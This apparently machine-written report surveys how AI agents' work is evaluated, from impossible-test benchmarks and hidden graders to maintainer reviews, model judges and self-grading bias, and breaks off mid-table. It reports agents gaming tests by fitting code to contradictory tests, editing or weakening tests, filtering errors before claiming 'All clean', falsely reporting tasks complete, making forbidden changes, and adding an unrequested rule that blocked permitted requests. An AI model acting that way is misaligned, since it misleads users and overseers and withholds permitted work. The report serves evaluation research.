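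### Tests that contradict the request

A builder that can see the tests can also pass them by fitting the code to the tests instead of the request. This is usually hard to detect, because a good solution passes too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, with the tests altered so that no correct solution could pass. Some tasks had one expected answer changed, and others had a second test added that demanded a different answer for the same input. The agent was told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. Any pass meant that the agent had disregarded these instructions.

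In the 349 SWE-bench tasks that remained after checking, both the original fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one changed expected answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short LiveCodeBench problems with one changed expected answer, it passed 2.9%.

On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest ones. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, its rate fell from 54% to 9% when Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a human and end the attempt. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

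These models are more than a year old. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the LiveCodeBench part with three newer ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the passes came from tasks with one changed answer, where Sonnet's rate was 43%, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5 on the same kind of task. But Ghosh's agents had more tools and fewer attempts, so the figures don't show that models have become worse.

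These results also don't mean that 43% of Sonnet's ordinary passes are illegitimate. It passed 29 of 30 tasks on the unaltered versions, where an honest solution was possible. The impossible tasks measure what an agent does when the tests and the request conflict, and OpenAI found in its audit that real benchmarks contain such conflicts by accident. An agent might also believe, sometimes correctly, that the test is right and the description is out of date. The honest course then is to report the conflict and let the user choose.

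Finding the conflict before the agent starts would be better. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates the description and the tests into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. On altered ImpossibleBench tasks, it proved the conflict in 67.0% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol when the model could compare the altered tests with the originals. Without the originals, detection rates were 17 to 25 percentage points lower across the models, and a developer with a faulty test has no correct original to supply. The method also can't prove a conflict when the description doesn't mention the behaviour that the test checks.

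### Why the grader needs a clean environment

Hiding the tests almost eliminated passes on the impossible tasks, because an agent can't fit its code to an expected answer it never sees. But agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks when they couldn't read the tests. When Zhong and colleagues let agents read the tests but undid any edits to them before scoring, performance on ordinary tasks recovered, but agents could still fit their code to what they had read. A developer can get most of the benefits of both visible and hidden tests by giving the agent one set to work with and scoring its code on another set that it can't see.

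The second set of tests is of little use if it runs in the environment where the builder worked. The builder may have edited test files or the test runner's settings there, for good reasons or bad. It may also have installed a package or left behind a file or background program that its code needs but users won't have. The tests then pass on that machine and fail everywhere else, even if the builder didn't intend to deceive anyone.

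Ghosh's set-up avoids this. Each agent works without network access in a container, a disposable environment with its own files. After the agent finishes and the container stops, a program outside it copies the agent's files. The grader then runs its own hidden tests on that copy in fresh containers. The agent can't alter the copy because it is no longer running, and any edits it made to tests don't affect the result because the hidden tests come from outside its container.

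Grading the delivered files also ensures that the tested version and the submitted version are the same. In the finite-element study, an agent changed its code after testing in 15 runs. Of these, 14 came from a system that accepted any submission if the latest program run had ended without an error. The system did not check whether that program run had used the submitted code.

A clean environment protects the grader, but it can't show where a solution came from. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a blog post by Hamin and Edelman for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes gaming the grader from solution contamination, in which an agent obtains information that reveals the answer. In early runs of the finite-element study, agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, and Hamdi and colleagues had to isolate them. A copied answer passes hidden tests in a fresh container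 as well as an original one does, so the evaluator has to control what the agent can access while it works.

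## What does reading the diff add?

Somebody who reads the diff can judge not only how the code behaves but also whether the change is clear, fits the rest of the project and does only what was asked. In open-source projects, maintainers do this when they decide which changes to merge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers reject patches that have passed the hidden tests.

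### Passing patches that maintainers turned down

In a study from March 2026, METR had four maintainers review 296 patches that AI agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

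Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR included the 31 failing patches to see whether the tests had rejected good work. Those 31 covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of the problems.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with what their project decided years ago, so METR needed a baseline. It also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the three projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted figure is 50%, meaning they accept its patches half as often as the human ones.

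After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the hidden tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that about 58 of every 100 attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23, which the adjustment raises to 34 (23 divided by 0.68). Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human patches.

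The adjustment is rough because it assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and it can't show which rejections were mistakes. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the AI patches look worse. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The gap remains even when small objections are set aside. When METR counted as mergeable every passing patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way there, the models still scored only about half as high as on the tests.

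The maintainers refused patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. In the first two cases, the tests had passed a faulty patch. In the third, the patch may have worked, but the maintainer still didn't want it in the project. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the unsuccessful patches had only quality problems. GPT-5 did clearly worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

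The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks either, because the patches applied to old versions of the code. They knew only that the patches had passed a set of tests. This made the reviews less realistic, but it also means the maintainers found the additional faults by reading.

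### Putting a maintainer's criteria in writing

Reading every patch takes maintainers a lot of time, and their verdicts vary. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead has maintainers write down in advance what they would require of a good patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark. More than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grader combines several methods.

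| What the maintainer wants to know | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs hidden tests. If good solutions could differ in names or wording, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together |
| Does everything else still work, and does the code meet the project's formatting rules? | It runs the project's build and checking commands |
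| Do the agent's own tests cover the change? | It runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch change only what it needs to? | It compares the changed files and the number of changed lines with set limits |
| Is the code well written? | A language model reads the diff and scores it against a written criterion |

Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning the maintainer would refuse any patch that failed one. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

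One task shows what the tests alone would miss. The agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the error output, and then use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly used the function for only the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output passes. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of these warnings will go to the file and the rest to the screen. The maintainer had decided that this problem should block the change.

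Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps most of this method but has harder tasks than FrontierCode 1.1, with 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at launch, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison published in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

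The share of patches that a maintainer would merge should be somewhat higher than these scores, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style. The written criteria also only approximate a maintainer's judgement, and a language model applies some of them (a later section discusses how well models judge patches). Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria.

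Still, FrontierCode suggests that the problem METR found persists in newer models, and that merged human code is an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle cases that the merged versions didn't handle. An agent found a security hole in one of the merged versions.

### Edits to the tests themselves

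When a grader restores the original test files before scoring, the builder's changes to the tests don't affect the score, but they are still visible in the diff.

*Your coding agent can cheat on its tests*, a blog post by agnitripathi, describes such a case from SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark built from recent bugs. An agent had to fix a bug in conan, a package manager for C and C++. Its fix was correct, but it had also edited the unit test for that code to match the new implementation. The benchmark restored the original test file, ran its own tests and recorded a pass.

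In three of the four passing runs that agnitripathi examined, the agent had edited test files. This sample is tiny and covers a single agent, and the author was promoting a tool that looks for such behaviour. Editing a test also isn't necessarily cheating. If a fix changes what the program should do, somebody has to update the old expected answers, and human developers routinely do this in the same pull request. In the conan case, the fix was right, but the edited test wasn't evidence for it because the agent had derived the test from the fix.

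Edits to test files are so common that a judge can't treat every one as suspicious. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) built small projects and gave four coding agents a series of tasks in them, with hidden tests for every step. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps (88%), as they should have, because the tasks included writing new tests.

Dhuri therefore used a narrower screen that looked for three signs of weakened tests:

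- The agent removed a line with an assertion, the part of a test that compares the result with the expected answer, from an existing test file.
- The agent marked a test so that the test runner would skip it.
- The project passed with the agent's version of the tests but failed with the original ones.

The screen flagged 45 of the 504 steps (9%), all because agents had removed assertions (101 lines in total). Agents had not marked any tests to be skipped in these steps. The removals hid no failures, since the agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

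Even the 9% probably overstates the problem. A diff shows an edited line as one line removed and another added, so a screen for removed lines can flag an agent that only updated an expected answer. The third sign is more informative because it depends on how the code behaves. A developer can check for it in any project by running the old tests on the new code and reading the diff wherever the old and new tests give different results.

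Dhuri's result is reassuring about ordinary work, but his projects were small and the agents usually solved the tasks. Without special instructions, their final code passed 98% of the hidden tests, so they had little reason to weaken tests. An agent stuck on a hard problem might behave differently.

FrontierCode requires the agent's new tests to fail on the original code, which screens out tests that would pass without the change. But it would still let through a test based on a wrong assumption, like the imagined unit test for the query limit.

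### Requirements that nobody asked for

Hidden tests can show that a program fails without showing why, and the diff often helps to explain the failure. In part of Dhuri's experiment, the projects contained a page of general rules for agents. One rule was that any operation that can be retried, such as a payment, should require an idempotency key. The caller sends this code with a request so that the program can recognise a repeat and avoid, say, charging a customer twice. Another rule was to implement exactly what the task specified.

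OpenAI's Codex applied the first rule to operations that the task had never linked to it. Its programs then refused any request without a key, and the hidden tests never sent a key. Codex's pass rate on those tests fell from 99.0% without the rules to 67.7% with them. The tests Codex wrote itself all passed, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported the task as complete although more than half of the hidden tests failed.

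A reviewer who compared the diff with the task would have seen the new requirement at once. It is harder to decide whether it was a mistake. Dhuri concedes that the agent's reading was defensible, because the page also told agents to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. The other three agents had the same page and passed nearly as many tests as before. A reviewer can't tell from the diff which rule should have taken priority, but the person who wrote the rules can see from it that they conflict.

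### What the diff leaves out

As in the query-limit case, a reviewer who reads only the diff can easily overlook something that should have changed but didn't. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, the agent has to replace every warning in the program. If it replaces 19 out of 20, the diff contains the 19 correct replacements but not the warning the agent missed. To find it, the reviewer has to search the rest of the code for old warnings.

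Version 2.0 of FrontierCode puts more weight on such omissions. In one type of task, the request describes a bug in one part of the program, but the same bug exists in a closely related part, and the agent has to find and fix both. If the agent fixes only the one described, a reviewer who checks just the changed lines would approve an incomplete repair.

Reading the diff also can't establish how a program behaves when it runs. A reviewer may suspect that a change is slow, or that two processes will interfere with each other, but has to run the program to find out. The result may depend on the installed version of a package or the reply from an outside service, which may not appear in the diff. The plugin that hung at start-up had a fault of this kind, which is easier to find by starting the program than by reading its code.

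Finally, a diff covers only the files that the version-control software tracks. If the agent also deletes records from a database or restarts a server, the diff doesn't change. Deploying the new code doesn't change it either, so the diff can't show which version customers are using. For that, the judge has to look at the running system, which the next section discusses.

### The cost of a careful reader

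Agents produce diffs faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, or about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The kind of review a pull request received also changed.

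| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

Because there were so many more pull requests, the number with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled.

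A later judge can't tell from an approval without comment whether the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong or only glanced at the title. Human approval is therefore weaker evidence at a company where reviewers are overloaded.

It isn't clear that the code got worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a fault can go unnoticed for months, and these measures don't capture code that works but is hard to maintain, which METR's maintainers often objected to.

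The AI-written pull requests also took more effort to review. They took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, even after adjustment for size, and drew about 9% more human comments. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time probably came from slower reviewing. The data come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so results at other companies may differ.

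Evidence from open-source projects supports this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers tens of thousands of merged pull requests per quarter in AI research projects on GitHub. People usually reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written pull requests than of the others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines than before, on both AI-written and other code. A study by He and colleagues found no gap in human review when comparing similar pull requests by the same author, so part of the open-source gap may reflect who uses AI and for what kind of work.

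Automated review hasn't clearly reduced the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey that tested whether developers' use of AI in reviews was linked to how much they struggled with review volume. The results didn't support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem. They don't rule out a benefit, though, because interviews suggested that developers turn to AI review when they already have too much to read.

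Simple programs can direct a reviewer's attention by listing changes outside the files that the task concerns, removed assertions, and new tests that already pass on the old code. But somebody still has to read what they flag. Dhuri ran programs that searched the agents' final diffs for eight kinds of bug, such as unsafe database queries. They flagged 31 places, and he read them and found them all harmless.

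He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review, and track the code that nobody reads. Otherwise, a busy reviewer makes that decision one pull request at a time, and the record will show an approval whether or not the reviewer read the code.

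## What do the action log and the final state show?

Even a judge who looks at the running system can easily rely on the wrong evidence. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the agent that pushed a fix and called production "deployed and healthy" relied on a health result that showed an older commit (an earlier saved version of the code). Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started.

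The health result was real, but the service would have been just as healthy if the agent had done nothing. Tests of the new code couldn't have shown whether customers had the fix, because they would have run on a version that customers didn't have yet. A judge would have had to compare the commit in the health result with the commit that contained the fix. A similar comparison would have revealed the merge that an agent pushed to the wrong repository.

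Checking the final state is therefore useful only if the check covers the right object and its result would have been different without the agent's work.

### Reading the data behind the screen

After an agent operates a desktop program, an evaluator can check the final state by looking at the screen or by reading the program's own data. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, including spreadsheets, browsers and photo software. Each application has a checker, a program that inspects saved files, databases or settings and returns specific details, such as the contents of a certain cell.

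Human annotators judged 120 finished tasks. The checkers agreed with their verdicts on 113 tasks (94%), and a model judge agreed on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on single requirements, where the checkers agreed 97.3% of the time and the model judge 92.2%, but one wrong answer about a requirement can reverse the verdict on a whole task.

The model judge used the log to find the relevant steps and then graded mainly from screenshots. In one task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two neighbouring cells but typed both words into one, which looks almost the same on the screen. In another, the decisive error message was in a terminal window, which shows only part of its output at a time.

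A model that could open the spreadsheet file might also have noticed the mistake, so this experiment compares kinds of evidence as much as kinds of judge. Wei and colleagues also left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because programs couldn't reliably check all their requirements. In a diagram, for example, a program can confirm that an arrow exists but not always that it visibly connects the right two boxes, so a screenshot may be better evidence.

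The checkers themselves needed many repairs. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly easy tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with those of a model judge. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was at fault in 76 of them. One checker looked for photo tags in a database where the photo program no longer kept them, so it failed four requirements that the agent had met. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76 faults. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with those verdicts from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the checkers had been only about six percentage points better than the model judge.

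### A grader written before any attempt exists

Most real tasks come without an automated grader. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes one for each task. The agent receives the task and the starting state of the system, but no reference solution or official tests. It writes the grader before the task has been attempted, so it can't adapt the grader to what a particular builder did.

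The agent's instructions begin with a list of the evidence that the grader will have when it runs. For the simulated customer service of tau2-bench, this is the conversation, including the agent's tool calls, and the database before and after. For command-line tasks it is only the files that the builder leaves behind. Without such a list, an agent tends to assume that the grader will see whatever the agent can see while writing it. Three rules follow the list:

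- Every check must rest on evidence in the list. If comparing the system before and after can settle a requirement, that comparison decides, and the conversation counts only for what the state can't show.
- The grader may not use anything else, including solutions that the model remembers from training.
- If no listed evidence can show whether the builder met a requirement, the agent must declare it unchecked and not invent a criterion for it.

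The least obvious of these rules is that the database state takes precedence over statements in the conversation. A builder can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything, so a grader who accepts either the conversation or the database as sufficient evidence could pass an attempt that left the booking in place. Zhang and colleagues added this rule after they saw graders accept attempts in which the conversation contradicted the database.

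In one of their banking tasks, a customer asks about a fee rebate, and the agent has to verify her identity, check her transactions and leave a card application in the database. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and removed the call that records the identity check, along with its result. Without that call, the bank would have no record of the check, but in the remaining conversation the agent still asks for the customer's details and she gives her date of birth. A grader written without the Veritas instructions found the date of birth and accepted the run. The Veritas grader looked for a new entry in the verification history, found none and rejected the run, as the official scoring did.

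A task about proteins illustrates the rule on unchecked requirements. The builder has to predict which positions in six protein sequences carry an unnamed feature, and only one exact answer is correct. Two graders written without the Veritas instructions contained guessed answers. Both were wrong, so the graders rejected the reference solution. The Veritas graders checked the format and whether every listed position held cysteine, the amino acid that carries the feature in all the examples. They accepted the reference solution, but would also have accepted a list of the wrong cysteines. Anyone who relies on a pass from such a grader needs to know what it did not check.

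### How well the generated graders agree with official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with those of the official scoring, after removing tasks and attempts on which they found the official scoring to be faulty. Simple agreement can be misleading here. If 90 of 100 attempts are wrong, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the official verdict 90 times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

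kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own pass rate but gave its verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the grader that rejects everything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 90%, so its kappa is 0.

On 166 attempts at 58 tau2-bench tasks, Veritas had a kappa of 0.79. The next-best grader, Claude Code without the added instructions, had a kappa of 0.73. If a third of the attempts were right and each grader passed a third, chance agreement would be 56%, and these kappas would mean agreement on about 91% and 88% of attempts.

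That lead is small, given that two runs of plain Claude Code differed by 0.08. Zhang and colleagues had also developed Veritas on these same tasks. Veritas also led on three other benchmarks, two of which played no part in its design. All these comparisons used the model GLM-5.2. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own Codex wrote better graders than Veritas on all three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

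Removing the evidence list and its rules lowered kappa on tau2-bench only from 0.79 to 0.73. Removing a separate set of general principles, such as accepting correct work in an unexpected form, lowered it to 0.25, because the graders then rejected too many correct attempts. Even the full system's main fault was that it was too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so a rejection there is weak evidence that the work is wrong.

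### Four ways of scoring the same conversations

Official scoring compares the final state with a correct one, which a company whose agent serves real customers usually doesn't have. Many companies instead have a model read the conversation and give a verdict. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tests whether this is an adequate substitute, using 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench.

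In one run, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The official scoring fails the run because the database is wrong, but the model judge passes it.

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was very consistent but missed most failures. When it read a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the official scoring only 56.2% of the time, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the official scoring failed.

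Im also tested giving the judge the policy document, and a much simpler method that uses no model. That method compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one.

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's output. In 53, the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, and 11 of those involved a forbidden change like the cancellation. In 55 conversations the agent had done everything right.

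| Evaluator | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Wrong decisions missed (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official scoring | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Check at the moment of commitment | 0 | 29 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, full log | 10 | At least 44 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full log | 6 | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full log and policy | 0 | 2 | 40 |

The check at the moment of commitment caught every forbidden change and also 13 cases in which the agent failed to make a required one. Most of the errors it missed were required changes that the agent made at the wrong time or with the wrong content. For example, an agent that books a seat on the wrong flight would pass. To use this check, a company also has to specify in advance which kinds of request should lead to a change.

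The policy document didn't help the weaker judge, which missed all 11 forbidden changes even with the policy and the full log. The policy made the stronger judge so strict that it marked most of the correct conversations as failures. None of the model judges did significantly better than the simple check at deciding whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

The agents in this study were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are old, so the results are better evidence about the evaluators than about how often current agents make forbidden changes. The human labels are also less reliable on some questions than on others. Even after discussing their criteria, Im and the colleague agreed in 74% of conversations on whether the agent had complied with the policy (a kappa of only 0.31). No automated evaluator did better on this question than a rule that always answers "compliant".

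### Correct results reached by unacceptable steps

Comparing the final state with the correct one can't reveal how the agent got there. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline task in tau2-bench in which the customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, upgraded the cabin to business class to make the booking eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy doesn't permit. It also never checked whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. Both reservations ended up cancelled, which matched the expected final state, so the agent received full marks under the official scoring.

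How often a passing run contains a violation depends on what counts as one. In runs that passed the official scoring, *PolicyGuide* (2026) counted the database changes an agent made without first doing a lookup that the policy required. For a standard agent, these made up 25.4% of changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A common violation in Claude's runs, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, was minor.

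Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, also counted false statements to customers as violations. They found that 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, contained a violation. Their judge was GPT-5, which was given the policy. In Im's study, a strong judge that also had the policy wrongly failed 40 of 55 correct conversations, so the upper end of this range may be too high. But *PolicyGuide* also found many skipped steps, and its count doesn't depend on a model's overall impression of a conversation.

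The opposite problem arises when the correct outcome is no change. In 24 of the airline tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined, the reference solution leaves the database untouched. In 23 of these, the official scoring checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. A judge has to read the conversation to tell whether the agent properly refused the request or said nothing.

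### What the log reveals behind a passing check

Coding agents also skip steps in ways that a passing test doesn't reveal. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) uses both fixed checks, such as tests, and a model that reviews the whole session log. Its 16 tasks come mostly from interviews with programmers about their recent work. Each agent does every task twice, once with a relaxed simulated user and once with an irritable one.

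Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the fixed checks in 23 of 32 sessions. The reviews found overstated or unverifiable claims about validation in 13 sessions. Only nine sessions failed the fixed checks, so at least four of those 13 passed them. In some sessions, the agent claimed that all checks were clean although the log showed two of the project's checks had failed. In others, it ran a few selected tests instead of the full build the user had asked for.

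An agent that passes more checks doesn't necessarily work more carefully. In Podivilov and colleagues' own coding assistant, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 87.5% of sessions and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 81.2%. But DeepSeek scored 50 out of 100 on avoiding problems such as missing validation and unproductive loops, while Opus scored 64.

A log can also show that something other than the agent caused a failure. Kimi K2.6 came last in the comparison, with a pass rate of 42.9%. The reviews traced many of its failures to malformed tool calls, which Podivilov and colleagues attribute to a fault at the company that served the model. A judge who saw only the final state would have concluded that Kimi was bad at programming.

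These scores come from a model judge, GPT-5.4, and Podivilov and colleagues haven't published a study of how well it agrees with people. They work for the company that makes one of the tested assistants. All the tasks are in Java. The review comments are more useful than the scores because they point to places in the log where a developer can look up the command and its output.

### Long logs and selective records

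Logs are often too long to read in full, and shortening them can remove the decisive line. Im also tested safeguards in which a model had to approve each change before the agent made it, but this model received only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one conversation, an order's status came at character 950 of a database reply. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status, and the safeguard then ended the conversation. In the retail tasks, 59% of tool replies were longer than 800 characters. Overall, the safeguards didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes.

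A complete log doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. Im had shortened long conversations for the judge in the main experiment, and so repeated the test with full logs. GPT-4.1 mini still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes.

The builder also determines much of what the log contains. It writes its own messages and chooses the commands whose output the software records. The agent that filtered its code checker's output and announced "All clean" left a log with no errors in it because its filter had removed them. A judge therefore has to examine the commands as well as their output, and repeat any check whose full result the builder didn't keep.

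## Does a separate judge correct self-grading, and what should it see?

Few developers have time to check an agent's commands one by one, so they often give the job to a language model. This judge can be separated from the agent in three ways: it can start in a fresh session without the agent's conversation, it can be a different model, or it can work without something the agent wrote, most obviously the work report. Many systems combine these separations, but each addresses a different weakness.

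### A judge in its own session

In an account Anthropic published in 2026, one of its engineers described a system that builds whole web applications over several hours without human help. The engineer had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre, so the system divides the job among three agents, all running on Claude.

The *planner* turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It leaves most technical details open, because a mistake there would carry over into the code. The *generator* is the builder and works in stages, adding one feature at a time. The *evaluator* is the judge.

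Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. In one project to build a game-making tool, the level editor stage had 27 criteria. Because the agents settle the criteria before any code exists, the generator can't later pick criteria that suit what it has built.

When the generator finishes a stage, the evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also checks the database, then scores the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The stage fails if any score is below its own threshold, so good visual design can't make up for broken functionality. After a failure, the generator receives a detailed list of what went wrong.

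The evaluator chooses which parts of the application to inspect, which removes one form of self-grading. But the generator still helps write the criteria, and both agents would inherit any misreading in the planner's specification.

Claude was a lenient judge even in a separate session. In early runs, the evaluator tested superficially, and when it found real faults, it reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Even then, it missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. The engineer still found it far easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

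The engineer gave the full system and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a tool that makes retro video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost over 20 times as much, and its version was playable, though a character sank into a platform and a wall blocked the way.

This is an engineering account, not a controlled trial. The full system also had a planner that expanded the request into 16 features, and it used far more computing, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. The engineer also tuned the evaluator to match their own judgement, then judged the results themselves.

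The evaluator's benefit also depended on which model built the work. The first version used Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the stages and ran the evaluator at the end. The evaluator was an unnecessary expense on work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped with the hardest parts.

*Self-Attribution Bias*, a study from March 2026, provides more systematic evidence that a model judges work in its own conversation more leniently. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. They gave their own patches higher scores than identical patches attributed to other models. A fresh session can remove that attribution, because nothing in the conversation presents the patch as the judge's own.

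### Do models favour their own work?

A model might still favour its own work if it recognises the style or simply finds it familiar. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes this as a linear correlation.

Such a preference is hard to measure because a model may rate its own answers highly when they are in fact better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate bias from a real difference in quality, for example by using tasks with checkable answers. Another method is to ask several judges to rank the same answer.

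In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the outside judges ranked them. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of all judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of how agents handle complaints, each of four judges gave its largest advantage to models from its own family. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek judges.

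The preference seems to weaken when there is no style to recognise. In the first experiment of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the models judged selections they had made, which contained none of their own wording. They gave their own selections higher scores on average, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness. However, labelling a judge's own output as another model's lowered the output's average score from 5.16 to 4.60, about a third of a standard deviation. Hiding names may therefore help more in some settings than it did with the medical answers.

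The evidence on coding agents is limited. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026), six models built a small task-management program from different kinds of specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all 90 results from 1 to 10, and GPT-5 then rescored a sample, which produced 28 usable scores.

| Who wrote the code | Sonnet 4.6's average score | GPT-5's average score | Difference |
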